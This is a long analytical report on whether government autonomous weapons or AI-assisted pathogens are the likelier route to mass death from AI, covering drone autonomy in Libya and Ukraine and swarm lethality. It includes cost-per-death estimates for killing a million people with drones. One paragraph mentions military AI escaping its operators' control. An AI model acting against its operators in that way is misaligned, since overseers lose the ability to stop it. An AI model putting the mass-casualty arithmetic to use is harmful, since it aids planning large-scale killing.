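# Government autonomous weapons as a route to mass death from AI, compared with pathogens and other misuse

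## What is being compared, and how

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone choosing each one. Navies have relied on simple kinds for decades, mainly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap drones and better image recognition have since made it feasible to build autonomous weapons that hunt people. The United States, China, Russia and several other states are investing in military AI.

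Autonomous weapons are only one way AI could help kill large numbers of people. A small group might use AI to design a pathogen, make a nerve agent or shut down a country's power and water. Researchers call such deliberate harm "misuse". They use "uplift" to mean how much more able a person is to do harm with AI than without it.

One view holds that governments' weapons are AI's likeliest route to mass death. Governments have money and factories that no terrorist group can match, and a constant motive to build such weapons, since each fears that a rival will field them first. *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an essay by an AI researcher in the US magazine Current Affairs, comes close to this position. The writer calls weapons the "scariest application of all" and complains that talk of "bad actors" leaves out the US Department of Defense, which by the writer's account spends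 more on AI weaponry than anyone else. The writer finds stories about a chatbot helping someone make a bioweapon only "semi-plausible". The argument is that weapons are a more direct use of AI, because steering vehicles and recognising objects are already military tasks, while a chatbot's advice can't kill anyone until someone has carried it out in a laboratory. But the writer also doubts that any single AI weapon will matter as much as the nuclear bomb, so the essay supports a claim about likelihood more than one about scale.

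The rival view is that a pathogen made with AI's help is the greater danger. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), because its potential for destruction is very large and it is difficult to defend against. He explains that a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas defenders must quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people (quoted in a critical essay, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*).

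Much of the quarrel between these positions comes from what each side counts as a weapon, as mass death and as plausible.

### Degrees of autonomy

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. Autonomy is a matter of degree, usually described by a person's place in the "loop" that runs from spotting a target to firing at it.

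With a person in the loop, someone must approve each attack. An ordinary remotely piloted drone, for example, streams video to a pilot, who steers it and fires. With a person on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Many warships have a radar-guided gun of this kind as a last defence against missiles. Missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst, so the gun fires automatically, but the crew can switch it off. With a person out of the loop, nobody takes part after launch. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the radar.

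*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports that dozens of countries have used the ship guns for years. Torpedoes that home in on sound date from the Second World War. A 2017 survey cited in the paper found 49 deployed weapon systems that could engage targets without an operator's involvement. A weapon's place on the scale can also depend on the mode it is in. The sentry guns that South Korea briefly stationed on its border with the North, for example, had an optional autonomous mode. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether a person chose a given target, even when they know which weapon struck it.

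Drones with terminal guidance are common and easy to mistake for fully autonomous weapons. A pilot picks the target, and onboard software steers the drone through the last part of the attack. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose what it would hit. How observers classify these drones affects what they report. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, wrote in *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) that "slaughterbots" were a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, described current drones as largely remote controlled and expected the need for speed to push people out of the loop over decades. These accounts probably differ partly because they define autonomous weapons differently.

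Targeting support systems propose or rank targets for people, who then order the strike. The US magazine Reason described this arrangement in Gaza, where Israeli software marked the targets and human pilots carried out the attacks. Such software can still raise a death toll considerably if it produces targets faster than anyone can check them, even though a person is involved in every strike. These deaths count towards the case against government military AI, but not as deaths from autonomous weapons.

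### How many deaths

This report uses thresholds of one thousand, one million and ten million deaths. An event that kills at least a thousand people is a mass-casualty event. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths, from one event or a series of directly connected events, over a period of minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world. They chose a number between the two given in an earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who thought that 10,000 deaths might not qualify as a global catastrophe and that ten million would.

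Past disasters help show how far apart these death tolls are. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses that attack to introduce malicious use of AI. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki together killed at least 214,000 people, still well short of a million. Covid-19 killed about seven million by the official count. The influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million, and each world war killed more than ten million.

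*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a much higher threshold. It defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, though people can be affected without being killed. Writers who agree on the facts about drones can therefore disagree on whether drones are a catastrophic risk.

A government that killed two million people inside its own borders would pass the threshold of one million deaths but fail the condition about several regions. Leaving these deaths out of a comparison of routes to mass death would be perverse, so this report applies only the death threshold to killing within one state.

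### Three meanings of "most plausible"

The most plausible route to mass death could mean the one most likely to kill a thousand people, the one with the highest expected deaths (the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability), or the one most likely to kill a large share of humanity. Each definition can give a different answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that over ten years each route either produces one fixed death toll or kills nobody.

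| Invented route | Chance over ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in a regional war | 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| A war that turns nuclear | 1% | 100 million | 1,000,000 |
| An engineered pandemic | 0.01% | 4 billion | 400,000 |

The drones are by far the most likely to kill a thousand people, the nuclear war has the highest expected deaths, and only the pandemic could kill half of humanity. The ranking by expected deaths is also fragile. If the chance of the pandemic were 0.03% instead of 0.01%, its expected deaths would be 1.2 million, more than the nuclear war's. No one can measure probabilities that small, so this ranking may depend on a guess about the rarest event in the table.

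Real disputes often follow this pattern. One anonymous expert, quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, attributed between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine to AI-enhanced drones. That estimate bears on the first meaning, although casualties include the wounded, and the hundredfold range shows how hard it is to estimate what casualties would have been without AI. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith considered what could destroy civilisation. He ranked AI-assisted bioterrorism first and thought that hunting people down with an army of robots would be "fairly hard". His answer is compatible with the anonymous expert's. Even a single analysis can produce two rankings. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, calls war the biggest threat from misuse of advanced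 AI, yet singles out bioweapons and cyberattacks as uniquely dangerous in the near term.

### How government weapons could lead to mass death

The most obvious way autonomous weapons could cause mass death is direct killing, in which armed forces use them against enemy troops or a population. The usual example is a drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate on a shared task. If each drone carries enough explosive to kill one person, deaths can rise only as fast as factories produce drones. Partly for this reason, Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms could kill a million people in the near future.

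Escalation between states needs far fewer machines. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" for great-power war and nuclear war. Automated forces react quickly, which leaves commanders less time to think. People under pressure tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgement, a habit known as automation bias. Complicated systems also have accidents, and an accident between two hostile armies can look like an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that such accidents could escalate before anyone can intervene. States could also use AI in nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, people and procedures by which they decide on and order nuclear use. In a war that began this way, nuclear warheads would do most of the killing, and how much of the death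 toll to attribute to AI is a matter of judgement. Maas and colleagues rate the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as a much more likely source of global catastrophe than swarms.

A third possibility is that rulers could use autonomous weapons against their own subjects. Mass killing has always required many people, some of whom refuse, desert or change sides. A ruler with enough obedient machines would no longer depend on them. Amodei emphasises biology but also takes this sort of power seriously. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him imagining a swarm of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" directed by a powerful AI. Maas and colleagues reach a generally sceptical conclusion about autonomous weapons, but they include mass repression and genocide among the under-explored cases that might be exceptions.

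Finally, there is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that writers on military ethics focus on physical weapons and the dehumanising effect of algorithmic decisions, and give this danger too little weight. The paper also acknowledges that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm even where AI runs strategic weapons.

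These differences explain why authors do not all classify autonomous weapons the same way. Grey and Segerie list them under misuse, beside bioweapons and cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism under malicious use but discuss autonomous weapons under the pressures of an arms race. The second scheme suits escalation better, since a government may build these weapons purely for defence and still help start a war that nobody wanted. Counting only deliberate misuse would leave out the deaths in such a war.

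### Scale, actors, readiness and barriers

This report applies the same four tests to each route, because the routes are as different as a drone factory and a virus. Scale is the number of people a route could kill, and how it kills them matters as much as the number. A drone must reach its victim, and killing the next person takes another drone or another charge, whereas an infection copies itself. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Covid-19's omicron variant had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing.

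The test of actors covers who could take the route and who would want to. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats deliberate extermination by a small group with AI assistants separately from extermination by a state or large institution. This distinction is also useful at lower death tolls. Few governments could build a million armed drones, and those governments have cities and armies that an enemy could attack in retaliation. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and expect AI to enlarge that group greatly. With that many people able to create a pathogen, an attack may require only one who is willing.

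Readiness is how far a route has moved from description to use. A small success can make a route look readier than it is. A drone that finds and kills one soldier shows that the parts work together, but not that an army can build, launch and coordinate the hundreds of thousands of drones needed to kill a city's population. An AI model that answers laboratory questions well is similarly far from enabling someone to cause a pandemic.

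Barriers are obstacles such as missing skills, scarce materials, laws, detection and defences, and they differ in who controls them. A government that requires human approval for each strike can drop the requirement in wartime, and perhaps only its own courts, legislators and officers could stop it. A terrorist can't make a company stop screening orders for dangerous DNA, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that benchtop machines for making DNA could let a buyer avoid the screening.

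## Drones in Ukraine: how far machines already choose their targets

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known early claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya, and it remains unsettled. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli drove back the army of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the fighting. It wrote that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage for students of the law of war.

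The panel's sentence lists remotely flown aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so a reader can't tell which of them hit whom. News outlets soon went further and reported that a machine might have killed people with no human decision. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* is typical. But a drone that can attack without a data link may also attack with one, as the journalist James Vincent pointed out in an article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints.

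Experts who read the same paragraph disagreed. Zak Kallenborn, a drone specialist, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets, though he said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether a Kargu-2 had attacked people autonomously. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, was more sceptical. Long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, so any particular death could have had another cause.

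STM, which makes the Kargu-2, gave two accounts of the drone. Its publicity material advertised machine learning that let the drone respond to targets such as vehicles and people. After the headlines, an STM representative, Guleryuz, told reporters in a denial carried by EurAsian Times that the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, and that a person should stay in the loop. Remnants of a Kargu-2 found in Libya prove only that the drone was there. They can't be used to tell which account is right because, as Kallenborn told The Verge, a Kargu-2 in autonomous use looks exactly like one under manual control.

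Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument over a "first kill" was misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he wrote that the legal question was whether the drone could tell a fighter from a civilian, or recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. That is a fair legal point, but whether the machine chose its target matters a good deal for judging how ready autonomous weapons are. The evidence on this from Ukraine is much better than the evidence from Libya.

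### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

The most common weapon at the Ukrainian front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with a camera, a battery and usually about a kilogram of explosives. A pilot wearing goggles watches live video from the drone and steers it into the target. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, says the drone costs about $500 and can fly for about 15 minutes while carrying explosives.

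An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio, and this link is its weak point. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise drowns out the commands, the drone drifts off course or crashes. Choussat calls radio jamming the most important defence against drones in this war. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, especially as the drone drops low for its final dive.

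An army can respond to jamming by replacing the radio link with a cable, or by adding software that lets the drone operate without a link. If the software makes every decision on board, there is no link to jam. Each side's jamming has therefore given the other a reason to automate its drones, even where neither set out to build an autonomous weapon.

| Guidance | Who picks the target | Effect of jamming | Use in late 2026 |
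|---|---|---|---|
| Radio piloting | A pilot watching live video | Can break the link at any point in the flight | Common |
| Fibre-optic cable | A pilot watching live video | None on the control link | Common |
| Terminal guidance | A pilot, before the software takes over | Little once the software has locked on | Common, and spreading to longer-range drones |
| Onboard target choice | Software, within limits that people set before launch | None on the choice of target, though it may disrupt satellite navigation | Rare |

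Autonomy is only one way to meet the demand for drones that resist jamming. Another is a fibre-optic drone, which needs no AI and unspools a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, for up to 40 kilometres by Choussat's account. StrategyPage's *Winning* (April 2026) put the share of drones with such cables at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's national AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had scaled up cabled drones while Ukrainian firms worked on AI targeting, and that the cables had turned out far more effective.

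Terminal guidance came into wide use more slowly. The pilot flies to within sight of the target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the video link is lost. TFL-1, a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia fitted machine vision to its Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023 and that Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. In mid-2025 the institute still judged that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

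That judgement was out of date within months. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, reports that short-range FPV drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale during 2025, and that fixed-wing drones, which strike further behind the front, followed in 2026. The low added price helps explain why it spread so quickly. An FPV drone with TFL-1 built in costs $448, only slightly more than an ordinary one, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*.

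Autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. A fourfold gain would mean that at most a quarter of piloted drones' strikes succeeded before. But a soldier named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tried was "raw, unfinished tech" that lost track of vehicles moving over rough ground.

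### Drones that pick their own targets

The last step is to let software search the camera image for a kind of object, such as a truck or a person, and attack whatever matches. There is little evidence of this in combat, and much of it comes from weapons sellers and the warring sides, who stand to gain from such claims.

The most dramatic claim is that, in a Ukrainian test in mid-2024, operators sent ten quadcopters to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found there, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Over the target area, the drones switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode". The claim became public only in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist. His current company was not involved.

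No video showed what the drones attacked. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that pilots flew other drones over the area afterwards, saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. This is weak evidence, because the test took place close to Chasiv Yar, one of the most fiercely contested towns of the war, where artillery or a piloted drone could have killed them. A later article, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), still treated the claim as unconfirmed.

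Company representatives at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that Ukraine's government bans AI in the final stage of an attack. Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units use openly, so they may have meant that software must not choose the target. Even so, Ukrainian firms are working on software that does so. A June news report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026) names the drone maker SkyFall among the companies quietly testing software that singles out people. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires.

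A drone's specifications reveal little about whether its crew or its software picks the targets, as two weapons already at the front show. Choussat calls Russia's V2U, a small attack drone that can track people, "semiautonomous", while Ukraine's military intelligence described it in 2025 as able to search for and select targets by itself. The same uncertainty surrounds the Hornet, an attack drone that Perennial Autonomy makes and Ukraine uses, with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but a crew can also use it to confirm a target and then lock onto it. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine launched over 10,000 of them in the three months to September. The Kargu-2 raised the same problem with a handful of drones, and it now applies to thousands.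 If crews routinely left the choice to the software, onboard target choice would already be common, but the number of launches doesn't show how often they did.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Most later commentary draws on it.

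The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type that looks like a model aeroplane. Ukrainian experts and officers believe that its operators programmed it to fly to that petrol station and then search for an object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank. It hit a wall instead and exploded, and the fragments killed three people. It is possible that neither the operators nor the software had targeted them.

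Investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so that flew that day transmitted radio signals. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are popular with students and start-ups for robotics. Ukrainian officials said the data on the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted. They found stored images of the terrain, which would let the drone steer by landmarks, and code that showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

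Of these findings, only the code suggests that the drone selected a target. The missing antennas and the radio silence rule out a pilot on a radio link, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio link either. The terrain images show that the drone could navigate by sight, but it might also do that on the way to a fixed point. The public account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

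Outside sources have confirmed only part of this account. Officials showed the Times two other drones that had failed to explode. Its reporters photographed the modules, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The Russian news outlet Meduza, in *NYT* (2026), points out that the investigation never shows the remains of the fatal drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The evidence for her claim about the Russian programme is strong. The fatal drone was probably choosing a target when it crashed, but this is not certain.

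Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That is right in that nobody could approve or stop the final attack. But even on the Ukrainian account, people had chosen the petrol station and the software chose only which part of it to hit, which makes the drone very different from a machine that searches a city for people to kill.

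Both armies have continued testing. Ukrainian officials say Russia began its trials over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026 and has also aimed at military recruitment centres. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine was testing its own self-targeting systems in Crimea, where nobody has reported deaths from them. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that used autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, and that the systems run on widely available parts such as a $100 single-board computer. But "autonomous guidance" covers several abilities, and the autonomy of other Russian drones and cruise missiles is limited to navigating without satellite signals. Ivan Luzghin, an analyst she cites, thinks Russia was using that week's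 daylight raids on Kyiv to calibrate terminal guidance.

### Output, hits and cost

Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, roughly 900 times as many, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. It says Ukraine had the capacity to double this in 2026 if foreign money arrived. In *Fighting for Survival*, a blogger's study of the drone war, Vernon expects a smaller rise, to almost 7 million in a year.

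Russian output is harder to determine, and the best guide is how many drones each side uses. StrategyPage estimated in April 2026 that Ukraine was using 30 percent more drones than Russia. If output followed the same ratio, Russia would have made about 3.5 million FPV drones in 2025. This figure is rough because the ratio covers drones of every type and does not account for stockpiles.

In July 2026, Choussat attributed 80 percent of the war's casualties to drones. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reports that drones kill or severely wound 35,000 Russians a month, and that Ukraine wants to raise that number to 60,000. Armies at war have reason to exaggerate enemy losses, and both the 80 percent and the 35,000 include the wounded. But even if the true monthly number were half as large, drones would pass the threshold of a thousand deaths many times over each year.

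Most drones fail to hit a target. Choussat writes that jammers, nets, guns and other drones stop 75 percent of some types from reaching theirs. The hit rate depends on the model, the crew and the defences, so no single figure holds for the whole war. Vernon finds that the best units and drones perform almost ten times as well as the worst.

These numbers can be used to check Founders Pledge's claim that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. At $500 a drone, that allows two drones per death. But if only one drone in four arrives, each arrival costs $2,000, and some of those drones hit an empty truck or wound a soldier without killing him. A cruder estimate for the whole war divides 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 420,000 Russians killed or severely wounded, which gives about eleven drones, or some $5,400, per casualty. This overstates the cost of killing soldiers,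 since many drones attack vehicles and buildings and others are still in storage. The $1,000 figure is therefore plausible for a good crew with a cheap drone, but probably too low as an average.

The same arithmetic explains why terminal guidance spread so fast. If better software triples the share of drones that hit and adds little to the price, the cost of each hit falls by almost two thirds. An army short of money and soldiers has a strong reason to buy that software, whatever its view of autonomous weapons.

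### Why people still pick most targets

Nearly all of these casualties follow a human choice. In November 2026, AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* described autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread use, although Russia had deployed some in Ukraine. Piloted drones are deadly enough to terrorise a city. Human Rights Watch, citing the city council of Kherson in southern Ukraine, reports that drones killed at least 30 civilians there and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024. Russian forces used quadcopters to attack people cycling, walking or riding buses. The death toll in Kherson was ten times that at the petrol station, and it didn't depend on software that picks targets.

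AI can still cause some of the deaths when people choose the targets. If a drone loses its pilot's signal 300 metres from a trench, software can now guide it the rest of the way to kill the soldier the pilot selected. Without the software, the attack would have failed. Most of the extra casualties that one surveyed expert attributed to AI-enhanced drones probably come from attacks like this.

Armies keep pilots partly because choosing a target at the front is difficult. Choussat argues that so far only people can tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, or find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. CSIS is more optimistic, and says software can recognise targets despite decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, at an average range of about a kilometre in combat. Both claims can be true, because software that recognises a tank under a net may still be unable to identify whose it is. That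 can depend on where the front line ran that morning, since Russia and Ukraine both use many vehicles of the same Soviet design.

Even so, pressure to let machines choose targets is growing. Drone pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer notes, and an autonomous drone doesn't need a pilot. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

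The risk of hitting one's own side also depends on the place. Russia has tested self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine has tested its own in Russian-occupied Crimea. Each army has no ground troops in the place where it tested, so a drone couldn't kill them by mistake. If an attacker also doesn't care about civilians, "you can simply hit any target that moves", according to Ukraine's Azov brigade, which Choussat quotes.

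## Could drone swarms kill a million people?

The short film *Slaughterbots* popularised the fear that small drones could kill on the scale of nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, released it in November 2017, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell presented it at a UN meeting on conventional weapons. In the film, tiny drones recognise people and kill them without an operator. Their manufacturer claims that $25 million worth can wipe out half a city, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

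Russell said he wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". An army that flies ten times as many piloted drones at once needs about ten times as many pilots, who take time to train. If software flies the drones and picks the victims, the attacker doesn't need those pilots, and only money, factories, transport and the enemy's defences limit the scale of the attack.

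Kallenborn (2020) made a formal argument for this idea in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force. Because the US government alone has used twenty definitions of the term, he instead asked why people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from others. He found three reasons: they can kill very many people, they can't spare civilians, and they kill by unusual means such as radiation or disease. He concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms share the first two features. A buyer can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any threshold of harm, and software can't reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a fit soldier from a wounded one. If governments classified these swarms as weapons of mass destruction, treaties that ban such weapons from the seabed and outer space would apply to them.

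The point about adding drones is weaker than it seems, because a buyer can also add rifles or artillery shells until the total passes any threshold. The cost of each additional death matters more, as does whether the drones would reach anyone. Kallenborn himself considers swarms less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and a poor strategic deterrent. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes the attack would succeed, and there are many ways to stop drones. Researchers at Bard College counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market, and an attack on the links between the drones might disable a whole swarm. Kallenborn thinks swarms would be most effective against people with little protection, such as infantry in the open or crowds of civilians.

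Kallenborn also distinguishes true swarms, whose drones share information and adjust to one another, from "drones en masse", which people coordinate. The difference matters more for getting past an army's defences than for the death toll, because a thousand drones that each hunt alone could kill as many unprotected people as a thousand that cooperate. Ukraine's experience with single drones is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating what a mass attack would cost.

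### The price of a death

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made the best-known estimate in 2020, and Maas and colleagues examine it in their chapter on military AI. Aguirre supposed that a small armed drone could cost as little as $100. If half the drones kill their target, each death takes two drones, or $200. He doubled the cost to allow for delivery, which gives $400 a death. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million.

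Ukrainian prices and hit rates give a higher cost per death. If each drone costs $500 and one in four reaches its target, the cost is $2,000 per drone that arrives, or $4,000 after doubling to cover delivery. That is ten times Aguirre's estimate, even if every drone that arrives kills someone.

Most of the drones Ukraine uses do not appear to kill or critically wound anyone. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*, reports 819,737 drone strikes confirmed on video in 2025. Nearly 240,000 of them killed or critically wounded a Russian soldier, while others hit targets such as vehicles and drones. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or at least 2.4 million. On these figures, about one in three drones hit a target and one in ten caused a casualty. The ministry does not say how many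 of the casualties died. If half did, Ukraine used about twenty drones for each death.

| Assumptions | Price per drone | Drones per death | Drones for a million deaths | Cost, doubled for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's estimate | $100 | 2 | 2 million | $400 million |
| Ukrainian price, one drone in four arrives, every arrival kills | $500 | 4 | 4 million | $4 billion |
| Ukraine's record in 2025, if every casualty died | $500 | 10 | 10 million | $10 billion |
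| Ukraine's record in 2025, if half the casualties died | $500 | 20 | 20 million | $20 billion |

The price per drone is the most certain number here. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives a slightly lower price, which would cut the last three totals by a fifth. The casualty count is less certain. Ukrainian units earn points for each verified strike and exchange them for equipment, so they have a good reason to film their hits but also some reason to exaggerate them.

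It is also unclear how well drones' record against soldiers predicts how many civilians they would kill. Only about three in ten confirmed hits in 2025 were on people. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians would not use drones on trucks and radar sets, so the estimate of ten drones per casualty may be too high. But the pilots in Ukraine could pick their victims and try again after a miss, and current software does both much less well.

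### What wartime production has changed

Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (November 2026). His figure leaves out bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) reports a capacity of more than 8 million a year, which is consistent with his figure. President Zelenskyy put output of all types at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

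All of these figures come from one side of the war, and estimates for earlier years disagree. The Institute for the Study of War credits Ukraine with close to 3 million FPV drones in 2025, well below the Australian centre's 4.5 million. There is little doubt about the growth. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) cites a ministry statement that drone deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025.

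At 8.5 million a year, Ukraine makes 4 million FPV drones in less than six months and 10 million in about fourteen months. Ukraine and Russia together could make the 20 million in the last row in about fifteen months at their 2026 rates.

This output overturns one of the reasons Maas and colleagues gave in 2023 for thinking that swarms were unlikely to kill a million people soon. They argued that armies bought few drones, delivery would be difficult, and states already owned deadlier weapons. For the first point, they cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Ukraine now makes that many FPV drones in about three and a half days. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast was presumably about larger and more expensive aircraft, but a cheap drone carrying a kilogram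 of explosives is also lethal.

Maas and colleagues recognized that higher drone production could undermine their argument. They noted that consumers bought about 5 million drones in 2020 and that forecasters expected sales of 9.6 million in 2030. If all those supply chains made weapons, they wrote, attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe could become possible. They also thought that a state facing an enemy of similar strength might greatly increase production. Russia and Ukraine have both since done so, and Ukraine's output of armed FPV drones is already close to the 2030 forecast for the global consumer market.

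Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for a large state either. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* listed four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk: a price below $1 a drone, slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, defences that lag behind, and armed forces willing to use swarms against civilians. Killing one million people would not require drones that cheap, because a large state could afford to spend even $20 billion. In October 2026 the European Union still had $17.2 billion of that year's defence support for Ukraine unspent, according to Powers.

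### Getting the drones to the victims

Delivery remains a serious obstacle because nearly all of the millions of drones in these totals are short-range. They kill soldiers because the two armies are only a few kilometres apart. They cannot reach a city far behind the front unless something else carries them most of the way.

Drones that can fly that far are scarcer and cost far more. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, Ukraine would make about 110,000 a year, little more than one percent of the number of FPV drones.

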